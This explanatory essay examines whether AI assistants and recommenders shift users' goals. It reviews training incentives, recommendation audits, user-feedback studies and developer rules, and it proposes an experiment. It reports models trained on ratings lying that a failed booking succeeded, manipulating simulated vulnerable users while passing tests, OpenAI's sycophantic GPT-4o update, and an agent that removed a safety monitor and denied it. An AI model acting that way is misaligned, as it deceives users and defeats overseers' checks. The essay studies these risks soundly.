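If developers reward only single replies, changing someone's goals may not increase the system's reward. Over one project, rated as she goes along, the writer's story scores 1.8 and the novel 2.7. The incentive to change her goals appears only when training also counts the second project. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people with two possible states of mind. If a permanent change raises the person's long-run average rating, then making that change gives the best real-time score once training counts ratings far enough into the future.

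Short training episodes do not remove every incentive, though. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will favour it. YouTube explored looking further ahead partly to avoid clickbait. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system has an incentive to influence users only if it is trained to look between 6 and 15 steps ahead, so a shorter or longer view would remove the incentive.

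It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender that chooses one video at a time may still account for long-term effects if it makes each choice by predicting how long the user will keep watching afterwards. That time depends on its later recommendations, and each retraining updates the predictions to include their effects. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions and stable conditions, repeated retraining leads to the same behaviour as long-term planning.

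Some developers now train directly on longer-term outcomes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a mental health support chatbot called Ash to improve a mix of user behaviours, including whether people came back over several days. In a live test, more users returned. In simulated conversations, training only for return visits produced less than half the predicted gain of the full mix, because a single reply has little detectable effect on whether someone returns. Training can therefore fail to exploit an incentive when the signal is too weak.

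But a short-term signal can substitute for the long-term one. Rewarding the simulated chatbot only for getting users to agree with it produced 95 per cent of the full mix's predicted gain in return visits. Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding such signals also led users to write shorter messages. Users then seemed less distressed partly because they disclosed less. The researchers used the wider mix to avoid this.

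### Who gives the ratings

Companies often train assistants on ratings from paid annotators, who read a conversation but aren't affected by its consequences. An annotator who reads a conversation about a user's novel doesn't become a short-story writer. Changing the user's goal therefore earns the system a higher rating only if annotators prefer conversations in which that happens. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the direct incentive is to influence the annotator, for example by flattering them or hiding information.

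This protection weakens when developers use real users' reactions to improve a system. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its social chatbots over 15 versions. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, but Meta also chose some training examples by predicting whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up. It then tested each of the eight released versions on real users for seven days, and seven of them increased engagement. Building on the versions that do well in such tests is similar to copying successful programs in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, although selection among so few versions is much weaker.

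The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that learns directly from live user feedback. The report argues that this reduces the risk of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in unintended ways, because the feedback reflects users' real preferences. But if the recommender has changed those preferences, the feedback reflects that change too.

Live feedback can also reward much simpler tricks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained on users' Love reactions began ending conversations affectionately, because such messages had received many of those reactions before. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. This supports the premise that training produces whatever behaviour scores well, but there was no sign that the model changed what users wanted. A system may learn an easier trick like this one instead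 of changing its users' goals.

### How easily wants change

An assistant may have little power over what people want. The letters sent to airport employees about carpooling changed almost nobody's commute. A recommender might also gain far more by matching existing tastes than by trying to change them.

Some preferences should be easier to change than others. Kanwal and Tran divide them into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and broad values. An assistant could probably move the woman from novels to short stories more easily than it could persuade her to give up writing, because the move changes a practical goal but she can still think of herself as a writer. Kanwal and Tran also cite research showing that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. People who ask an assistant what they should aim for may therefore be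 the easiest to influence.

Steering can raise average satisfaction even if it rarely works, provided failed attempts do little harm. Suppose the assistant tries to steer every aspiring novelist like this woman and succeeds with one in ten. If the failed attempts do no harm, average satisfaction rises from 2.7 to 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 2.97. But if they annoy the other nine enough to lower their satisfaction by more than 0.3 each, the average falls below 2.7.

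### Would users switch to a rival?

Competition could discourage an assistant from influencing its users if they noticed the influence, disliked it and left. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this would happen. AI that drew on personal context influenced people's decisions more, and people reported feeling more influenced, but the study detected no corresponding change in how they evaluated the AI. A company that relied on those evaluations would have missed the added influence.

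Competition may work better against influence whose appeal wears off. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people at first found AI that sought a relationship with them much more engaging, but its advantage shrank over a month. But a lasting change of goal also changes the standard by which the user compares assistants. The woman who now values a good story at 6 has no reason to leave the assistant that helps her write one, and may recommend it to other people who want to write novels.

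## What has been measured in AI assistants

In March 2026, Google added an AI assistant called Ask Maps to Google Maps. A driver heading for the Grand Canyon can now ask it which stops are worth making on the way. Travellers no longer have to start with a destination, so the app has more influence over where they go.

Researchers have started to measure which places AI assistants recommend and how people respond. They have also studied what happens when developers train a model on its users' ratings. They have much less evidence on whether assistants change people's goals.

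### Google Maps as an assistant

According to Daniel (2026), in *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini*, Ask Maps draws on information about more than 300 million places, including reviews, and on a person's past searches and saved places. In one of Daniel's examples, someone asks for a cosy place to meet friends after work, and Ask Maps suggests restaurants with vegan options because the user seems to like vegan food. Such inferences can be wrong. Someone who saved five vegan restaurants for a visiting friend might keep getting vegan suggestions after the friend has left.

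*New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026) announced tools in November for planning road trips, searching saved lists and finding appointments. *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) reports that Ask Maps can write a daily schedule for a long trip and recommend what to do at every stop. In the United States, Ask Maps can also phone local businesses to arrange appointments such as haircuts and car repairs. It is available in more than 200 countries and territories, after a launch in 30 European countries in November, according to *Google Maps Adds AI Trip Itineraries and Appointment Booking for the Holidays* (Newsroom America, 2026).

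A traveller who accepts a three-day itinerary with four stops a day has let the app propose twelve destinations, and may not look at any alternatives. Because the app helps choose where to go, the traveller no longer has the safeguard of a fixed destination. Daniel does not say how Google scores the answers or whether paid listings affect them.

### Which places assistants recommend

*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) audited the recommendations of four general-purpose assistants, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Pitenin listed 4,776 restaurants, cafes and bars in two tourist areas of Bali, then asked each assistant 96 questions several times. The questions were written as if by visitors such as backpackers, families and remote workers.

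The assistants never recommended 85.6 per cent of the venues. They made 9,791 recommendations, enough to name every venue twice. If they had picked venues at random, they would have missed only about 13 per cent. Obscurity doesn't fully explain the gap, because the assistants also missed 72.6 per cent of venues with at least 50 ratings.

No single venue dominated, though. The most frequently recommended one received 1.9 per cent of the recommendations, and the top 25 received 28.5 per cent. Each assistant also gave a noticeably different list when asked the same question again. Pitenin measured the overlap by dividing the number of venues on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five venues with two in common would score 2/8, or 0.25. The averages for the four assistants ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. The assistants therefore spread visitors over more places than appear in any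 one answer, but a visitor who asks only once sees only a few.

Venues were more likely to appear if they had many reviews, a website and listed prices. A higher star rating had no detectable effect on whether a venue appeared, but higher-rated venues were more likely to be listed first. These are correlations, and a restaurant with a good website may be better run in other ways. Norly, which funded and conducted the study, has a commercial interest in the subject.

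Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, found a similar pattern in large American cities. The restaurants that AI models recommended had three to five times as many reviews as a typical restaurant, but their ratings were at most a tenth of a star higher. Each person may still get a sensible suggestion, because a 4.6 rating from 2,000 diners is more trustworthy than a 4.6 from 12, but new and less busy restaurants may rarely be recommended to anyone.

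In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) tested whether models leave out restaurants simply because they don't know about them. They ran two versions of an audit covering five models and 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities. In the first, they asked for ten restaurants near a neighbourhood on behalf of 320 imaginary users, who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby. On average, the models never named 94.2 per cent of the venues. In the second, they gave each model a list of 100 real venues to choose from, and the average model still never chose 41.5 per cent of them for any user.

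A restaurant that one assistant leaves out may not have a much better chance with another. All five models left out the same 18.8 per cent of listed venues, about nine times the share expected if their omissions were unrelated. In Bali, the assistants often differed in which venues they recommended most, so models may leave out many of the same places even when their top recommendations differ.

Newer models covered slightly more of the market. GPT-4o-mini missed 97.7 per cent of venues in the first version of the audit, compared with 91.1 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. Letting GPT-6 Luna search the web did not broaden its recommendations, and in three of the five cities it narrowed them. Web search was much more useful for finding doctors. Ibrahim and Zaki could find a matching real clinician in the right city for only 11 per cent of the doctors one model recommended without search, but for 64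 per cent when it used search.

The recommendations also depended on the user's income. From the same 100 venues, the models chose places for the richest users where customers spent more than twice as much as at the places chosen for the poorest. When Chen and colleagues gave every user the same generous budget, a gap of about $13 per purchase remained. The models apparently made assumptions about what richer people like, as well as what they can afford. Someone on a low income who has saved up for a birthday dinner might therefore not hear about the place she would enjoy most. However, the imaginary users stated their income, which real users may rarely do.

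Chen and colleagues warn that the extra visits and reviews could create a feedback loop, but they did not test for one.

These audits measured the options that assistants offer, not what people chose or wanted.

### Do people act on the recommendations?

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked volunteers' web browsing to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They looked at cases where an assistant named a brand that the person had not searched for or visited the pages of in the previous week. They then compared browsing over the next seven days with browsing in similar periods before the conversation.

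| Share of people who did this within seven days | Before a recommendation | After a recommendation | Before a passing mention | After a passing mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Viewed the brand on a retailer's site | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Searches for the recommended brands rose by 4.4 percentage points, compared with only 0.6 for competing brands that the same answers did not mention. This makes it unlikely that people searched for more brands simply because they were about to go shopping. It is still possible that people described what they wanted in a way that pointed to one brand, and would have found it without the assistant. Iannelli and Ai did not assign recommendations at random, and both work for Scrunch AI, the company that runs the tracking panel.

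The study measured choices over one week but did not observe purchases. It covered well-known brands, so many recommendations probably reminded people of a brand they had already heard of. That would change which brands they considered rather than their tastes.

Fewer than one in ten people searched for the recommended brand. That was still a much larger response than the airport employees' response to letters about carpooling, but searching for a brand takes far less effort than changing a commute.

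### Training a model on its users' ratings

An assistant's advice may change if developers train it to earn better ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

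In one test, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. If the user decides not to go, they no longer need the booking, and the model avoids a poor rating.

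This is close to goal substitution, because the model steered the user away from a goal it could not satisfy. But the user was another language model, and the conversations were only two turns long. The experiment shows that training on ratings can teach a model to steer users, but not that the steering would work on a person or that its effect would last a week.

Williams and colleagues also varied how many users could be exploited. In therapy-like conversations, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A tester who checked 50 random users would have a 36 per cent chance of meeting none of the vulnerable users. The researchers had put clues about gullibility in those users' backgrounds,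 though, so real people may be harder to identify.

Existing safeguards worked poorly. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data reduced manipulation only slightly. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

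The simulated users rewarded manipulation, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a later paper, has the same limitation because its models were trained to win over simulated audiences. It suggests that real people might penalise invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge, so simulations could exaggerate how well deception works.

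Nie and colleagues report that, in week-long tests with real users, the best new versions of Meta's social chatbots increased the depth of engagement by up to 19.4 per cent. Another version reduced it by 2.9 per cent, even though the automated scoring model that guided training had rated its replies higher 70.7 per cent of the time, a larger share than for the successful versions. That version also used far more emojis. Training had evidently reinforced something that raised the model's scores more than it appealed to users.

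The live test caught this mistake because users responded badly, which they might not do if a chatbot had changed what they wanted.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

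OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces the company's first statement, adds that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback.

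User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the update. The small number of users who tried it in testing seemed to like it, and most of the other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for excessive agreement, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users.

The episode is strong evidence that approval can be a poor guide in a real product, but weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have caused the problem.

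OpenAI described how the model behaved, not how its users' beliefs or goals changed. An overly agreeable assistant often supports a goal the user already has. It might tell an aspiring novelist that her weak first draft is brilliant. If she believes this and stops revising, she ends up with a worse book, but she still wants to write a good novel and wrongly thinks she has. An honest reader could correct her mistake, but the criticism might not matter to her if she had come to care less about writing a good novel.

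### How people rated potentially harmful conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI model to judge whether each of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They checked the model's classifications against human ones.

Distorted value judgements are the closest of these to a change of goal. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. After talking to Claude, they start giving more weight to titles or pay, even though they really value creative fulfilment.

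| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Ratings when the risk was moderate or severe | Ratings when the user seemed to have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Still favourable |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

*The ratings come from a separate set of conversations on which users chose to give feedback.*

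Severe cases were rare, but a rate of 1 in 2,100 would still mean about 700 conversations in a sample of this size. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. The risk was concentrated in certain topics. The classifier flagged about 9.5 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but almost none about software development.

Users usually asked Claude to tell them what to do or to write a message for them, and they mostly accepted the answer. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. Anthropic therefore describes people as voluntarily giving up their judgement, and Claude as going along with this instead of redirecting them.

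The ratings suggest that training on immediate approval can reward conversations that users later regret. Training instead on the lower ratings people gave after acting might offer some protection. But the researchers may have identified who had acted partly by their regret, in which case this selection would explain some of the low ratings.

Later ratings would also be less useful for detecting goal substitution. Someone whose goal has changed may have no regrets, just as users who adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations favourably.

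Replacing users' ratings with an automated judge might not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues found that a model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to undermine the user's judgement.

The researchers also looked for dependence and found severe signs of it in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, such as users saying they could not get through the day without Claude. They do not count ordinary loss of skill as disempowerment, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By that standard, the diner who forgot the way to her restaurant is not disempowered as long as her phone works.

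In the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. The researchers saw only single conversations, so if a user asked for help choosing a less demanding career, they could not tell what she had wanted a month earlier or whether Claude had influenced her. They therefore measured the potential for distorted beliefs, values and actions, along with signs of dependence, but not changes in goals over time.

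### Has an assistant changed anyone's goals?

Experiments can show whether an AI caused a change, which conversation records usually can't. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. They measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, with real stakes attached to decisions. They also measured separately how often the model used manipulative tactics. Separate measurements are useful because a model can try to manipulate someone and fail, or change their mind with a good argument.

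Changes in people's goals need to be studied over longer periods than changes in their opinions. A person might change her mind about a policy in ten minutes, but giving up on writing a novel may take months of small decisions. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes real-world evidence on the cumulative effects of AI use as scarce.

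None of this work shows a deployed assistant causing goal substitution. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because records of single conversations and week-long engagement tests could not have revealed it.

### When assistants help people attempt more

An assistant can also make ambitious goals more realistic. Beacock and colleagues studied 51 people who used AI chatbots every day, and concluded that people's use depends on whether they feel the chatbots give them more agency. This is evidence of how capable people feel, not of what they achieve. Daily users may also be unusually satisfied, since people who felt less capable with a chatbot would have had a reason to stop using it.

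Suppose the aspiring novelist writes short stories because she has only a 10 per cent chance of finishing a good novel. If an assistant's help with plotting raises that chance to 30 per cent, the novel becomes the better choice and she starts writing it. She has taken on a more ambitious project without changing how much she values novels or stories. Ask Maps might similarly lead someone to take a three-day road trip that had always seemed like too much work to plan.

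This makes the overall effect on people's goals harder to measure. Suppose that, out of 100 writers, ten give up their novels because an assistant has persuaded them to prefer short stories. Another ten start novels because the assistant has made it more realistic to finish one. A survey that only counted novelists would show no change.

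## How to judge and test an assistant's influence on goals

A shy man has lived in the same city for years and spends most evenings at home. He tells his AI assistant that he dislikes unfamiliar places. The assistant keeps mentioning a chess club in a district he has never visited, and one evening he goes. Two months later, he plays there every week and has begun to explore nearby streets.

A woman starts learning Spanish so that she can talk to her partner's parents. Her assistant congratulates her every day she practises and tracks her streak. Single-word quizzes are the quickest way to keep the streak going, so she mostly does those. A year later she is proud of her 365-day streak and no longer minds that she still can't hold a conversation.

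Both people now want something different and are happy about it, but most of us would welcome the first change and object to the second.

### Four standards

We could judge a change in a person's goals by whether they approved of it beforehand, whether they approve of it afterwards, whether they would approve of it after reflecting on accurate information, or whether they are better off by some independent measure.

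| Standard | Shy man | Language learner |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Objects | Objects |
| Approval afterwards | Approves | Approves |
| Approval on informed reflection | Probably approves | Probably objects |
| Independent measure of welfare | Better off, if the measure is loneliness | Worse off in a speaking test, but perhaps better off in a happiness survey |

A user's approval afterwards fails as a test of an assistant's influence, because the influence also produces the approval. Carroll and colleagues extend their example of Alice, who asked her assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although the outcome might have horrified her at the start.

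Suppose a streak counter gets 90 of every 100 learners to approve of their Spanish course, however little they learn. A survey would find 90 per cent approval whether the course was good or useless, so the developers couldn't use it to tell which they had built. Regret is more informative. If the woman were unhappy about her year even after all that praise, her unhappiness would count strongly against the assistant.

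Requiring approval beforehand protects the woman, who would have refused a plan to give up on conversation, but it would have kept the shy man at home. It can also cause the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's current preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have questioned.

People can avoid some of this problem by approving a kind of influence instead of a particular result. The shy man might refuse the chess club but agree to one suggestion a week that makes him slightly uncomfortable. The Nairobi workers foresaw much of the effect of a first visit, so people can have some idea of what they are agreeing to. It is less clear whether they can foresee how months of suggestions will change their tastes.

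Informed reflection separates the two cases better. Someone could tell the man how other shy people felt after a few visits, and tell the woman how little conversation people learn from word quizzes. But whoever picks the facts can steer the answer. The woman should also reflect before the influence begins, because after a year of praise she may hear the same facts and decide that she prefers the streak. The man, however, can't fully know what an evening at the club is like until he has spent one there.

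A speaking test avoids these problems, because the assistant can't improve the woman's Spanish by changing her opinion of it. But somebody still has to choose the measure. A happiness survey might favour the streak, and would also count against Derek, who wanted to be a poet even if it made him miserable.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single course of action is best by every state of mind the person could reach. Both of these cases are ambiguous. A reasonable compromise is to let people reflect on accurate information, then check the results against the goal they started with. Later regret would count against the assistant, but later approval would not count in its favour. The justification needed also depends on the stakes. A bad evening at a chess club takes up only a few hours of the man's time, so suggesting the club needs much less justification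 than a year of steering.

### When a recommender should make no suggestion

A suggestion can also leave someone's goals alone and simply waste their evening. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose two rules for when a travel recommender should hold back. They score an outing in much the same way as the diner scored her restaurants:

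net benefit = *enjoyment* − *travel cost* + *chance*

Chance covers whatever the recommender can't observe. A score of zero means that the person would have done just as well not to go.

The probability rule allows a suggestion only if

Pr(*net benefit* ≥ 0) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. The recommender estimates the probability as Φ(*m* / σ). Here *m* is its estimate of enjoyment minus travel cost, σ is its uncertainty, and Φ is the function that turns the ratio into a probability under a bell curve. In the researchers' simulation, σ is 1/√*n* after *n* pieces of feedback from the user, but never less than 0.15.

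If an outing has an estimated net benefit of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the recommender's decision depends on how much feedback it has. After one piece of feedback, σ is 1 and the outing has a 58 per cent chance of turning out well, so the recommender doesn't suggest it. After 25 pieces, σ is 0.2 and the chance is 84 per cent, so it does. A threshold below 0.5 allows suggestions whose estimated net benefit is negative. At a threshold of 0.3, a recommender with one piece of feedback can suggest an outing with an estimated net benefit of −0.2, because the outing still has a 42 per cent chance of turning out well.

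The regret rule compares the suggestion with the best alternative. It allows a suggestion only if

expected value of (*best available net benefit* − *net benefit of the suggestion*) ≤ *r*

where *r* is the most regret that the designers will tolerate. The diner's restaurant scored 4 and her cafe scored 5. The restaurant could easily pass the probability rule, but its regret is 1, so it fails the regret rule if the limit is 0.5. On a wet evening, the restaurant might score −1.5 and the cafe −1. The regret is then only 0.5, and the restaurant passes the regret rule even though the diner would do better to stay at home.

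Uğurel and Yabe say they compare the suggestion with the best option the user would have found alone, but their recommender compares it with other candidates on its own list. If the shy man had been planning to visit his sister, the recommender would not count the visit he gave up. The best candidate on the list also has an estimated regret of zero by definition, so this version of the rule can change which place the recommender suggests but can't by itself require the recommender to suggest nothing.

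### What happened to the simulated travellers

Uğurel and Yabe tested both rules on 250 simulated residents of a grid-shaped city. Each resident drove to work and then to a leisure activity, such as a meal, a museum or a workout, every day for 60 days. Some residents looked for the best option, some took the first acceptable one, and some repeated their last choice. The recommender learned from their feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measured the results on day 60. They averaged five runs and compared each with a matching run that had no recommender.

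| Recommender | Average net benefit | Outings worse than not going | Residents worse off than with their own choice | Residents better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Probability rule (α = 0.6) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Regret rule (*r* = 0.94) | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% | 53.4% |

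The standard recommender raised the average slightly but left almost as many residents worse off as better off. Residents who already looked for the best option did worse on average with it than with no recommender.

Each rule cut the share of residents harmed by about a fifth and closed about half of the gap between the standard recommender and perfect knowledge. Uğurel and Yabe report improvements of roughly 30 per cent and two-thirds, but their detailed results don't support figures that large. The residents who were still worse off lost an average of 0.35 to 0.38, nearly as much as the 0.39 lost before. The difference between the two rules is smaller than the variation between runs, so neither is clearly better.

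Stricter rules eventually do more harm than good, because they also block useful suggestions. If a recommender makes a suggestion on a fraction *p* of occasions, then

average = *p* × *benefit of its suggestions* + (1 − *p*) × *benefit of people's own choices*

Suppose people's own choices average 0.05. If a recommender makes suggestions 60 per cent of the time and those suggestions average 0.30, the overall average is 0.20. A stricter recommender's suggestions might average 0.40, but if it made them only 20 per cent of the time, the overall average would fall to 0.12. In the simulation, a threshold of 0.9 or more blocked every suggestion. The best limit on regret was a loose one that ruled out only the worst options.

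These travellers are simulated, they all drive, and nobody has checked their behaviour against that of real individuals. The ranking of the recommenders stayed the same in 34 of 35 checks with different assumptions, but every check used the same basic model. One assumption is that accepting a suggestion makes a traveller more likely to accept later ones, up to a limit, whether or not they enjoyed it.

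The model also gives each resident fixed tastes, so it can't show how the rules would handle changing goals. The rules would probably share the weaknesses of the standards they resemble. The probability rule would keep the shy man at home, because the chess club looks like a bad evening by his current tastes. Once the woman's feedback favours the streak, a recommender that learns from it will rate another quiz highly, and both rules will allow the quiz.

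### What developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the October 2026 version of the company's Model Spec organises its guidance around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This affects how much an assistant should encourage people to rely on it. For example, an assistant that translated every word for a woman at dinner with her partner's parents would get her through the meal but leave her no better able to talk to them alone.

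*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the spec's passage that deals most directly with influence. The passage criticises both models that optimise for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model may point out overlooked consequences and help users reflect, for example before they send an angry email. It must not treat its prediction of what a user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

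This is close to the standard of informed reflection, except that the user has to do the reflecting. An assistant that followed the passage could tell the woman that quizzes alone won't teach her to hold a conversation, and ask whether that is still her goal. It could mention the chess club to the shy man, but shouldn't sign him up, even if it correctly predicts that he would be glad.

OpenAI also does not let its models override users for the users' own good. In March 2026, it explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that its models should not pursue that goal autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be making moral judgments for everyone.

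Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so the maker of a language app might be able to have the model promote daily use. Under the updated rules, the model should also use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. After a year of quizzes, nearly all of the woman's history is about her streak, and an assistant could easily conclude that the streak is her goal. Mowshowitz notes that the guidance warns against overgeneralising from such history, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and are little help in difficult cases.

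Anthropic uses a constitution in training its assistant, Claude, and expects that explaining the reasons behind it will make Claude more likely to develop good values. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

A written rule is not evidence that a model follows it. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

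Testers can check a single reply fairly easily by posing as the woman and asking whether her streak is teaching her Spanish, but this wouldn't show whether her goal changes over time. An assistant could congratulate her honestly every day for a year, within the rules each time, and her goal could still change. Studies of single conversations would also miss that change.

### A study that could detect goal substitution

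Uğurel and Yabe used simulation partly because withholding recommendations at random raises ethical and commercial concerns, but those concerns are less serious with volunteers. Language learning would be a good test because examiners can measure how well people speak.

The researchers could recruit adults who are starting Spanish mainly to hold conversations. Before anyone gets an assistant, each learner would take a short speaking test, rank several goals, and say how many hours a week they would be willing to spend on each. Learners would also say what kinds of influence they would welcome and predict what they will want in six months. Writing a goal down may make people stick to it, so the researchers could ask some extra recruits only why they are learning Spanish, then compare them with the other learners at the end.

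The researchers would then randomly assign the learners to four groups for six months:

- a textbook group, which gets no assistant until the study is over;
- a facts group, which gets the textbook and accurate information about how long fluency takes and what each kind of practice achieves;
- a standard group, whose assistant makes its usual suggestions;
- a goal group, whose assistant suggests only what serves the goal each learner wrote down.

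Suppose conversation stops being the main goal for 10 per cent of the textbook group and 20 per cent of the standard group. If the facts group also reaches 20 per cent, learning how hard fluency is could explain the difference. If the facts group stays at 10 per cent, the assistant probably did more than inform people. If the facts and goal groups are both at 10 per cent, the likely cause is the assistant's usual suggestions rather than simply having an assistant.

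After six months, the researchers would take the assistant away from a random half of its users for four weeks. If learners go back to practising conversation, the assistant probably only made quizzes easier. A second speaking test would show whether anyone struggles without help.

Finally, every learner would choose between free conversation lessons and a free quiz app of equal value, then reread their original goals and say what they think of the change. Examiners who don't know each learner's group would score a last speaking test. The strongest evidence of goal substitution would be if the number of abandoned conversation goals rose in the standard group but not in the facts group, and the standard group also spoke worse Spanish than the goal group.

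| Step | What it would detect | Time for each learner | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record goals before use | Whether goals changed, and in which direction | 1 hour | Researchers hold people's private ambitions |
| Ask for predictions | Changes that people did not foresee | 10 minutes | Small |
| Randomise access | The total effect of having the assistant | 6 months | Researchers must ask who used a rival assistant |
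| Randomise suggestions | The effect of the suggestions themselves | The same 6 months | A record of what the assistant suggested |
| Withdraw the assistant | Dependence, and changes that last only while the assistant makes something easier | 4 weeks without a useful tool | Small |
| Compare with original goals | Whether people got what they first wanted | 2 hours | Recorded speech, and files that link early and late answers |

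*Times are rough estimates.*

The same design would work for the shy man. Researchers would randomise whether the assistant suggests new districts, measure loneliness before and after, and then offer free rides of equal length to a familiar place and a new one. This would intrude more on privacy, because records of where someone goes reveal far more than a Spanish score. Collecting less data also has drawbacks, as the Cairo researchers found with their daily totals.

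The number of learners depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level,

people per group ≈ 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are the shares of each group that change their goal. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 196 people per group, or roughly 1,050 recruits in all if a quarter drop out. The withdrawal step splits groups in half, so it could detect only larger effects.

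Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent would take more than 3,800 people per group, which is beyond most university budgets, but developers could manage it. A company that already runs week-long live tests, as Meta does, could keep some volunteers on each version of the assistant for six months and ask them at the start and end what they are trying to achieve.
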